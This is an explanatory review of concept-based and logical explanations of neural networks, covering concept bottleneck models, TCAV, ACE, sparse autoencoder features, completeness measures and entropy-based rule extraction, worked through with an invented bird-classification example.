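# Concept-Based and Logical Explanations of Neural Networks: What Counts as a Concept and Whether the Formulas Are Faithful

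## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does logic add?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's decision in terms of properties that people themselves use, such as a striped coat in a photograph or a nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) in a molecule. Some of these explanations also state how the properties combine, using a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. This work is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Most current methods date from 2017 or later, and researchers have tried them mainly on networks that classify photographs and molecules.

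A program that does such sorting is a classifier. A neural network does it with layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer receives the raw input (for a photograph, the colour values of its pixels), and the last layer produces one score per class. Training adjusts the weights, over many examples with known answers, until the highest score usually falls on the right class. Anyone with access to the network can read off every activation, but the activations are just a long list of numbers without names.

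### Why important pixels are not yet a reason

Early explanation methods ranked parts of the input. A saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by how strongly it affects the class score, and the equivalent for a molecule is a list of important bonds. Such a map shows a person where to look, but they have to guess what mattered there. A bright patch over a bird's beak might mean that its colour, length or curve mattered. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between where a model attends and what it perceives there, such as "yellow beak". The right interpretation also depends on the question being asked. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which may be a good reason for choosing "husky" over "shih-tzu" but no reason for choosing "dog" over "cat".

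Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, so that a network could rely on the object, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which each one used. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the object and the caption had mattered. The workers picked the right one 52% of the time, when chance was 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment shows that a map can look informative while giving people almost no information, though it covered only two kinds of saliency map and the result may not hold for later ones.

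### Concept encoder and label predictor

Concepts come between the pixels and the class. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) describes them as intermediate, "high-level and semantically meaningful units of information" that people commonly use to explain their decisions. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) found competing, stricter definitions. A looser definition is enough for the mathematics. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as any function that gives each input a number, the concept score, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). This definition does not require the function to match the word that people attach to it.

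A concept-based model works in two steps. A concept encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into concept scores, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a class, so the model's answer is $f(g(x))$. These two terms are used in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the scheme its usual name, concept bottleneck model, because everything the predictor receives about the input has to pass through the concepts. One model in that paper scored ten clinical concepts in knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and graded the arthritis from those scores. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite its score and see whether the grade changes. This is called a concept intervention.

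Their other task was identifying birds in CUB, a dataset that has since become the field's standard test. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labeled with 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes and set their values for each species by majority vote. If more than half of the crows have black wings, for example, every crow is labeled as black-winged. As *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out, all photographs of a species then have identical concept labels.

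The bottleneck makes the model somewhat less accurate on birds. Koh and colleagues' model misidentified 24.0% of the photographs when its two halves were trained separately and 19.9% when they were trained together, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without a concept layer. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network.

### What AND, OR and NOT add

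The label predictor is often a weighted sum of concept scores. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) explain in *LogicCBMs* that designers keep it this simple so that anyone can read a concept's importance from its weight. But a concept's importance is only part of the reason for a prediction, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a network has to recognise an invented bird, the lake thrush, from three concepts (crest, red belly and spotted wings), each scored 1 or 0. Its weights are 2 for the crest, 2 for the red belly and 0 for the spotted wings. These weights show that the crest and belly count equally and the wings don't count, but not whether a lake thrush needs both marks or just one, because that depends on the cutoff. If the total has to exceed 3, a bird needs both marks, and if it has to exceed 1, either is enough. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*,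 Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) criticise feature-scoring methods in general because the scores don't show how the network combines the features.

A formula removes the doubt. "Crest AND red belly" is true only if both parts are true. "Crest OR red belly" is true if either part is true or both are. "NOT red belly" is true exactly when the belly isn't red. Logicians write AND, OR and NOT as ∧, ∨ and ¬. A truth table specifies a rule completely by listing the answer for every combination of the concepts. With three concepts, it has $2^3 = 8$ rows. The table below has two answer columns, one for the case where male and female lake thrushes look alike and one for the case where they differ.

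| Crest | Red belly | Spotted wings | Lake thrush? (sexes alike) | Lake thrush? (sexes differ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any truth table with at least one 1 among its answers turns into a formula by a fixed recipe. Take each row with the answer 1, join its concepts with AND, and put NOT before every concept that is absent. Then join the rows with OR. The result is in disjunctive normal form, an OR of ANDs. If the sexes look alike, the recipe gives

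(crest ∧ red belly ∧ ¬spotted wings) ∨ (crest ∧ red belly ∧ spotted wings).

The answer is the same with and without spots, so the wings drop out and "crest ∧ red belly" remains.

Now let the sexes differ. Males have a red belly and plain wings, females a pale belly and spotted wings, and a crested bird with both marks or neither belongs to some other species. The recipe gives

(crest ∧ red belly ∧ ¬spotted wings) ∨ (crest ∧ ¬red belly ∧ spotted wings),

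and nothing drops out. The best weights look very different. If all eight combinations are equally common, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error gives the crest 0.5 and the other two concepts 0. That is because a quarter of the red-bellied birds are lake thrushes, and so are a quarter of the rest; the same goes for spotted wings. Going by the weights, a person would conclude that only the crest matters. The formula has the belly and the wings in both halves, because each matters only in combination with the other.

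Choosing better weights doesn't help. Among crested birds, let $r$ be the weight of a red belly, $s$ the weight of spotted wings, and $t$ the total these weights must exceed for a bird to be included. Including the male requires $r > t$ and including the female requires $s > t$, so $r + s > 2t$. Excluding the bird with neither mark requires $t \ge 0$, so $r + s > t$. But excluding the bird with both marks requires $r + s \le t$, which is a contradiction. This pattern, in which a bird must have one mark or the other but not both, is called exclusive or (XOR).

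*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an extreme case of this pattern, in which a model outputs the XOR of any number of independent concepts, each true half the time. All the concepts together determine the output, but if any one is missing, the rest predict it no better than chance.

Real classes may have this shape too. Vemuri and colleagues mention the arctic fox, which is white or brown depending on its surroundings. They built a model that combines concepts in pairs through logical operations before weighting them. On the CUB bird photographs, it used an XOR for the Grasshopper Sparrow (mainly grey or olive-bellied, but not both). For the Ringed Kingfisher, it used "if the wings are spotted, the upper parts are black", which in disjunctive normal form is "¬spotted wings ∨ black upper parts". The model identified 81.1% of the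 birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck model.

These formulas aren't necessarily facts about birds, though. Vemuri and colleagues drew the pairs of concepts at random, having found that this worked as well as learning them, so the sparrow's rule depends on which pairs were drawn. A bottleneck model with a small neural network as its predictor can also represent either/or rules, but it reached only 72.6%, so the ability to express XOR can't fully explain the gain. The rules also depend on how the concepts are labeled. If a majority vote within each species set the labels, male and female lake thrushes would get the same ones, and the either/or pattern would be gone from the data before training began.

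In real cases, unlike in the toy table, concept scores fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they must be rounded, usually at 0.5. Barbiero and colleagues note that this makes inputs with the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) indistinguishable. The size of the table is also a difficulty, since 112 concepts allow about $5 \times 10^{33}$ combinations. In practice the table contains only combinations that occur in the data, and methods such as Barbiero and colleagues' entropy-based one first reduce the concepts to a few.

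### Local and global, post hoc and by design

A local explanation covers a single input, while a global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model. (Papers on graphs, among them *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), call these "instance-level" and "model-level" explanations.) In the thrush example, one row of the table is a local explanation, and the full formula is the global one. Kim and colleagues warn that local explanations can contradict each other within a class. This can happen even when both are correct. One bird is a lake thrush because its belly is red, and another is a lake thrush partly because its belly is not red. The full formula reconciles these explanations by joining them with OR.

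The other division is between post hoc explanations and models that are interpretable by design. Researchers make a post hoc explanation for a network already trained without it. A model interpretable by design, such as a concept bottleneck model, has the explanation built into its structure. Building it in usually requires concept labels for the training data, and it means replacing the existing network. Post hoc methods avoid both requirements, but they depend on the network having learned the concept. When Koh and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to read the bird concepts out of an ordinary network, they got 9.3% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% in the bottleneck models.

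A common post hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that copies the network's outputs. Azzolin and colleagues do this for graph neural networks and take their formulas from the surrogate. A graph neural network's input is a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers (the features) for each node. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and the features can record each atom's element. The network receives the edges as a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are joined. Each layer updates every node's numbers by combining them with its neighbours' numbers. For these networks, a local explanation is usually a piece of the graph, and a concept is a kind of piece that recurs, such as the nitro group.

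### Agreement, meaning and mechanism

Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation or surrogate gives the same output as the network. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what the network computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Papers often use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably, but a surrogate can match the network's output in every case and still compute it differently.

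Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will sound right, but nothing ties it to the decision it is supposed to explain. They also hold that people who build an "inherently interpretable" model have to prove that it is one, and this applies to bottleneck models too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy.

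Fidelity is easy to measure, and it can be very high. The formulas of Barbiero and colleagues matched their network on 99.9% of the bird cases, but on only 79.1% of intensive-care records. These figures compare a formula with the label predictor, so they don't measure whether the encoder's "red belly" score has anything to do with red bellies.

So a formula such as "crest ∧ red belly" raises three questions, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others.

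- **Agreement:** does the formula give the same answers as the network? One can count.
- **Meaning:** do the symbols stand for what their names say? If lake thrushes always appear on water in the training photographs, the score labelled "crest" might respond to blue backgrounds.
- **Mechanism:** does the network reach its answer in the way the formula describes? Suppose every crested bird with a red belly also has a yellow ring around the eye, no other crested bird has one, and the network uses the crest and the ring. The formula then agrees with the network on every photograph, and "crest" and "red belly" are true of exactly the right birds. Yet if someone retouched a photograph to make the belly grey, the formula's answer would change and the network's would not.

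## What makes a unit in a network a meaningful concept?

A formula such as "crest ∧ red belly" needs symbols, but a trained network has only activations, so someone has to decide which neurons, clusters or directions count as concepts. Researchers disagree about the criterion, and *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that a precise definition is "not easy".

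### Definitions in use

Ghorbani and colleagues list three desirable properties. An example of a concept should be *meaningful* on its own, so that different people see much the same thing in it, which is true of a patch of zebra skin but not of a single pixel. The examples should be *coherent*, so that they look like each other and unlike the examples of other concepts. The concept should also be *important*, meaning that it is necessary for the network to classify members of the class correctly.

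Poeta and colleagues, whom Lee and colleagues quote in their 2024 survey, define concepts as "human-interpretable high-level features of the input data" that matter to the model's decision. This definition drops coherency and keeps the rest. But if a concept must matter to the decision, stripes are a concept for a zebra classifier that uses them and not for one that ignores them. It then becomes pointless to ask whether a network uses a given concept, because the answer is yes by definition.

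Lee and colleagues' own default definition, which they call the most common in the field, avoids this. It counts anything that natural language can describe as a concept, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". The definition doesn't refer to the network, so whether the network uses a concept is a separate question.

In symbolic AI, the branch that reasons over explicit statements, a concept is a logical predicate, meaning a property that is true or false of each thing. A predicate gets its content from its relations to other predicates, so it doesn't need an English name. Lee and colleagues give the example of a head, which is part of a person, so a head in a picture should imply a person. They think explanation research has neglected such relations.

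The most exact definition of a concept comes from Formal Concept Analysis, a branch of mathematics that *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022) applies to neural networks. It starts from a set of objects $G$, a set of attributes $M$ and a table $I$ that records which objects have which attributes. For a set of objects $A$, let $A^I$ be the set of attributes they all share. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B^I$ be the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with $A^I = B$ and $B^I = A$. This means that $B$ contains every attribute the objects in $A$ share, and no object outside $A$ has all of those attributes.

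A formal concept can only be an AND of attributes, so an either/or class, such as the lake thrush whose sexes differ, needs several of them. If the objects are the eight rows of the truth table and the absence of a mark also counts as an attribute, the male, with "crest, red belly, no spots", forms a formal concept, and so does the female. But the two sexes share only the crest, which two other kinds of bird also have. The smallest formal concept that covers both sexes is therefore "crested bird", and "lake thrush" isn't a formal concept.

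Hirth and Hanika derive their attributes from the neurons in the last layer before the class scores. They set a threshold and give each neuron two attributes, "above the threshold" and "not above it". The resulting concepts are exact, but they mean nothing to a reader until someone connects the neurons to outside knowledge in a separate step.

The loosest definitions do not require a concept to make sense to people. Kůr and colleagues, for example, count any scoring function as a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, calls a concept a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise in different contexts, and adds that it "need not admit a natural human description".

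### From labelled examples to a direction

The simplest candidate for a concept is a single unit. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes network dissection, which measures how well the part of an image where a unit is active overlaps with a labelled object, such as a head. Single units often match these labels poorly, and some match a Boolean combination, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", better than any one label. Other researchers found that a weighted combination of units represents a concept better than one unit does.

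Such a combination is a direction. If a layer has $m$ neurons, its activations for one picture are a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space, and moving in a given direction raises some activations and lowers others by fixed proportions. Kim and colleagues find a direction for a concept of the user's choice and then test whether it matters to a class. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works as follows:

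1. A person collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped things, and a batch of random pictures. In some of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 pictures of the concept were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and the person records the activations at a chosen layer $l$.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The unit vector $v_C^l$ at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
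4. For each picture $x$ of a class $k$, such as zebras, one computes how the class score changes with a tiny step in that direction:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for class $k$.

5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ is positive.

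Suppose the layer has two neurons and the "striped" direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. For one zebra image the gradient is $(2, -1)$, so the sensitivity is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and more stripes would raise the zebra score. For another the gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the sensitivity is $-0.2$. If 80 out of 100 zebra images have positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 100 images with a sensitivity of just 0.001 each would still give the maximum score of 1.

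Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the score expected if a direction has no consistent effect on the class. They discard concepts whose scores do not differ significantly.

Most of the results Kim and colleagues report are what one would hope for, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. In the experiment with captions written into the pictures, TCAV scores closely tracked whether a network relied on the object or the caption. But a direction that passes the test may still represent a different concept from its label. When they learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The direction may stand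 for suits and ties as much as for chief executives, since the two appear together in the CEO pictures.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, note that TCAV also assumes a roughly linear relation between concept and output, so it can miss concepts that work through an XOR. For the lake thrush, for example, more red on the belly raises the score of a male and lowers that of a female. If the photographs show as many males as females, "red belly" gets a TCAV score of 0.5, which the significance test treats as no connection, even though no one can identify the species without looking at the belly.

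### Concepts that nobody asked for

TCAV can only test concepts that a person has thought of. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (automated concept-based explanation) to find candidate concepts without labels. ACE takes about 50 pictures of one class and divides each at three scales, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, removes segments far from the rest of their cluster, and ranks the remaining clusters by TCAV score.

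In a test of ACE's clusters, thirty people looked for the odd one out among six pictures. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. That is strong evidence of coherency, but the evidence for shared meaning is weaker. When participants described each concept in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This difference matters in a formula, because somebody with their back to the camera is a person without a visible face.

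ACE is most useful when it finds concepts that people would not have tested for. In a widely used image classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. They also pasted the four most important segments of each class at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages. A few randomly placed patches of skin were enough for it to recognise a zebra, for example.

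Clustering needs a measure of distance, and the choice can matter a lot. Hirth and Hanika assigned 100,000 pictures to whichever class had the connection weights nearest to the picture's activations, and counted how often this agreed with the network. For ResNet152V2, the agreement was 99.9% with ordinary straight-line distance and 31.4% with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the weight and activation vectors. For MobileNetV1, it was 57.5% at best. Which pictures count as similar therefore depends on the distance measure as well as the activations. Clustering also puts each segment in only one group. Kůr and colleagues describe an alternative, non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each piece of a picture as a weighted sum of a few directions, so a patch can be mostly fur and partly grass.

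### Sparse autoencoder features

In language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to unpack them. Barez and colleagues describe the standard version. An encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from it. Training minimises

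$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error of the activations. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of this penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate concept with its own direction in activation space. To name it, people or other language models look at the passages where the entry is largest and guess what they have in common. TCAV starts with a named concept and then finds its direction, whereas here the direction is found first and the name is a hypothesis about what it represents.

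The concept a feature seems to represent is often wrong in systematic ways. A feature that seems to stand for "starts with S" may stay at zero on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Barez and colleagues call this absorption. A formula containing "starts with S" would then be false for "short", even though the word starts with S. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may also split into several. A feature that responds to both senses of "bank" may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or uselessly into detectors that respond to the word in any context.

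Retraining is the more worrying test, because often fewer than half of the features reappear from a different random starting point, even with the same data and design. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to reappear. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features as one workable decomposition among several. They also want causal checks of whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's answers, whether the feature alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether it changes anything else.

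### Do the concepts suffice?

All of this judges concepts one at a time. As Yeh and colleagues point out, ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain very little of a prediction. They call a set of concepts complete if the concept scores contain enough information to recover the decision, and they measure it like this. Split the network into an early part $\phi$ and a later part $h$, so that $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. Compute the concept scores $v_c(x)$ by comparing the activations with each concept's direction. Then train a function $g$ that tries to rebuild the activations from these scores alone, and let the network's own later layers finish the job. The completeness score is

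$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the network is right 90% of the time, and the version that sees only the concepts is right 74% of the time. The completeness is $(74 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 0.8$.

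Keeping $h$ fixed ties the score to this particular network. But the formula compares accuracies on the correct labels, so the two versions could reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Kůr and colleagues measure how well the concepts recover the network's own outputs, and they prove a bound:

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

RE is the typical (root mean square) error of the activations that a decoder rebuilds from the concepts. FE is the resulting error in the outputs, and MCE is the error left by the best possible recovery. $L_g$ limits how much the later layers can magnify a change. If the rebuilt activations are off by 0.1 and $L_g$ is 3, the outputs are off by at most 0.3. A low reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder is therefore some evidence of completeness, although in a deep network $L_g$ can be so large that the bound is of little use.

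A set of concepts can be complete without explaining anything, as when every neuron in the layer counts as a concept. Yeh and colleagues' discovery method therefore optimises completeness together with a reward for concepts whose nearest image patches resemble each other and for concepts that differ from one another. Their ConceptSHAP score divides the credit among concepts by averaging how much each one adds to the completeness of the possible subsets of the others. In an XOR of ten independent concepts, each would get a tenth of the credit, whereas TCAV might find none of them.

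### Four hard cases

The definitions give the same result for stripes but different results for four kinds of unit that automatic methods can easily produce. The table shows which of these units would count as a concept under each definition.

| Definition | A texture with no name | A cluster of wheels and beaks | A cluster of leftovers | A good predictor that nobody can describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
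| Meaningful, coherent, important (Ghorbani and colleagues) | Yes, if people see the same thing in it | No | No | No |
| Interpretable and relevant to the decision (Poeta and colleagues) | Yes, if it affects the decision | Perhaps, if people notice both shapes | Doubtful | No |
| Describable in words | Only in a roundabout way | Yes, "wheel or beak" | Yes, "none of the others" | No |
| Logical predicate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
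| Formal concept | Depends on the attributes | Only if the two share attributes that nothing else combines | Only if absences count as attributes | Depends on the attributes |
| Reusable unit of information (Barez and colleagues) | Yes | No, it is two units | Doubtful | Yes |

The nameless texture is the least troubling case. People might all be able to pick out a certain weave from other fabrics but have no word for it. They would pass the odd-one-out test and fail the one-word test only because their vocabulary lacks a term. Showing them a few examples and coining a name would fix this.

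A mixed cluster is a bigger problem in a formula. If a cluster contained wheels and portholes, "dark ring" might describe it correctly, and it would only look mixed to a person. No such term covers wheels and beaks, so the symbol C for that cluster means "wheel OR beak". A person who sees a wheel as the typical example will read "NOT C" as "no wheels", when it also excludes beaks. The same problem can affect learned graph prototypes, which people also interpret through an example.

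Leftovers arise because k-means must assign every segment to a cluster. ACE deletes them, which makes the clusters more coherent but may discard something the network used. A network could also rely on the leftover category itself, for example by predicting "bicycle" whenever it detects no features of the other classes. The predicate "¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C" can express this rule, but a gallery of examples would not convey it.

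Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts is highly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain. But an unintelligible concept may instead come from how the method divided up the activations. For example, if the scores for "red belly" and "spotted wings" suffice for a decision, so do their sum and difference, because you can calculate either pair from the other. The second pair is just as complete but much harder to describe. It therefore takes further evidence to attribute an unintelligible concept to the network.

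### Must people be able to understand a concept?

Most work on concept explanations assumes that concepts must be understandable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) disagree in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, as do Barez and colleagues, who treat only some concepts as understandable.

Hewitt and colleagues argue from cases where machines play better than people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and they hold that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind it. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players. If networks do use such ideas, an explanation restricted to familiar words will leave them out or, worse, give them the nearest familiar name. Hewitt and colleagues also mention a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in a language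 model. Its activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, but calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches their own notion. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. This is their best argument because it concerns faithfulness. A vocabulary fixed in advance limits what anyone can discover about the network.

They also answer the objection that existing words can describe anything, if only at length. They reply that a long description is too clumsy to combine with other words, the way "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat". That is true, but they concede that a description may exist, so a concept that needs a long one would still count under the definition Lee and colleagues use.

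The best reason for requiring that people understand a concept is that a familiar name can be tested. If a score is supposed to stand for red bellies, anyone can check it against photographs of red-bellied birds. But whatever activates a unit labeled only "feature 4,081" counts as an instance of feature 4,081, so the label can't be wrong. This matters in practice because sparse autoencoders are unstable, and a feature that disappears on retraining may never have been one of the network's concepts. Understanding also matters because an explanation is meant for a person. Lee and colleagues compare concepts to an alphabet shared by the user and the model, which doesn't help if the user can't read it.

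The two sides are closer than they sound. Barez and colleagues accept concepts that have no human description, but they use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and they say there is little research on the other kind. Hewitt and colleagues want new words for concepts close enough to what people already know that they can learn them, and they distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. In their experiment, they taught a language model new words by training only the numbers that represent each word. One word stood for what the model treats as a good answer. People could then refer to the model's standard in a request without knowing what it was.

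It seems reasonable to let a description of a network contain concepts that no one understands yet, but to hold an explanation to a higher standard. Researchers can still check agreement and mechanism for a formula with a nameless symbol, since neither check uses the name. To check meaning, they can instead show people examples and test whether those people then sort new cases as the network does. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters. But all four had won world championship titles, and Schut and colleagues chose such players because they had the best chance of understanding the concepts. A concept that a champion can learn may remain opaque to a club player, just as "narrow joint space" means more to a radiologist than to the patient.

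## How is a logical formula extracted from a network?

Researchers write formulas about networks for two purposes. Some want to match a network's outputs with a formula that is true of an input exactly when the network assigns it to a certain class. Others want to describe one part of the network, usually by stating which inputs activate a single neuron.

Attempts to extract rules that copy a network's outputs go back to the 1990s. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* that the early methods suited small datasets and tended to produce a single set of rules resembling a decision tree, which was often unfaithful to the network. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, made the task easier by restricting the network. Every input to a Logic Explained Network is a named concept with a score between 0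 and 1, and training pushes the network to use only a few of them. The entropy-based layer of Barbiero and colleagues belongs to this family. Its inputs are usually labelled concepts such as bird attributes, though Azzolin and colleagues use learned prototypes instead.

### From weights to a formula

The entropy-based layer is the first layer of the label predictor, and each class has its own copy. In the lake thrush example, both sexes have a crest, but males have a red belly and plain wings, while females have a pale belly and spotted wings. A fourth concept, a long tail, is unrelated to the species. Suppose training gives two hidden neurons the weights below. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. With these weights, neuron 1 detects males and neuron 2 detects females, and the network's output is the sum of their outputs.

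| Concept | Weight to neuron 1 | Weight to neuron 2 | Relevance $\gamma$ | Share $\alpha$ | Rescaled $\tilde\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.325 | 1 |
| Red belly | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.325 | 1 |
| Spotted wings | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.325 | 1 |
| Long tail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

The relevance of a concept $j$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that lead out of it, $\gamma_j = \lVert W_j \rVert_1$. Barbiero and colleagues call this a first approximation, since later layers could still cancel out a concept with large weights. A softmax then makes the concepts compete for shares that add up to 1:

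$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

The user chooses the temperature $\tau$. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the most relevant concept, and a high one makes the shares almost equal. The table uses $\tau = 0.7$, the value in the paper's bird experiment. Next, the layer divides every share by the largest one to get $\tilde\alpha_j$, then multiplies each concept's score by its $\tilde\alpha_j$. The long tail's score therefore enters the network at 8% of its original value.

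A concept can appear in the formula only if $\tilde\alpha_j$ is at least 0.5. Since $\tilde\alpha_j = e^{(\gamma_j - \gamma_{\max})/\tau}$, its relevance $\gamma_j$ must be within $\tau \ln 2$ of the highest, so the temperature $\tau$ affects which concepts a reader sees. At $\tau = 0.7$ that margin is about 0.49, and the tail is excluded. At $\tau = 5$, the value for two of the other experiments, the margin is about 3.5, and with the same weights the tail would score 0.70 and stay in.

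During training, a penalty favours solutions with few concepts. It uses the entropy of the shares,

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j ,$$

which is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal. In the example it is 1.19, compared with 1.39 for four equal shares. Training minimises the ordinary classification error plus $\lambda$ times this entropy, summed over the classes, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

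A more common penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, worked less well than the entropy penalty. In a test with synthetic data, one class was the XOR of two features. The entropy penalty removed an irrelevant third feature, but under the common penalty that feature kept a rescaled relevance of about 0.99. One likely reason is that shrinking all the weights also shrinks the differences between the relevances, and the softmax depends on those differences.

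Once the network is trained, its user runs a set of photographs through it and rounds every concept score and every output at 0.5. Here are four birds:

| Bird | Crest | Red belly | Spotted wings | Output | Rounded row | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male lake thrush | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Female lake thrush | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Crested, with both marks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
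| No crest, red belly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

For the male, neuron 1 computes 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.6, and neuron 2 outputs 0 because its total is negative. (The tail adds less than 0.01.) The last two columns form what Barbiero and colleagues call an empirical truth table. The recipe for disjunctive normal form turns each row with a 1 into an AND clause and gives the same formula as before:

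(crest ∧ red belly ∧ ¬spotted wings) ∨ (crest ∧ ¬red belly ∧ spotted wings).

In larger tables, a standard procedure called the Quine–McCluskey algorithm removes concepts that make no difference, so it could still have removed the tail here if the tail had been kept.

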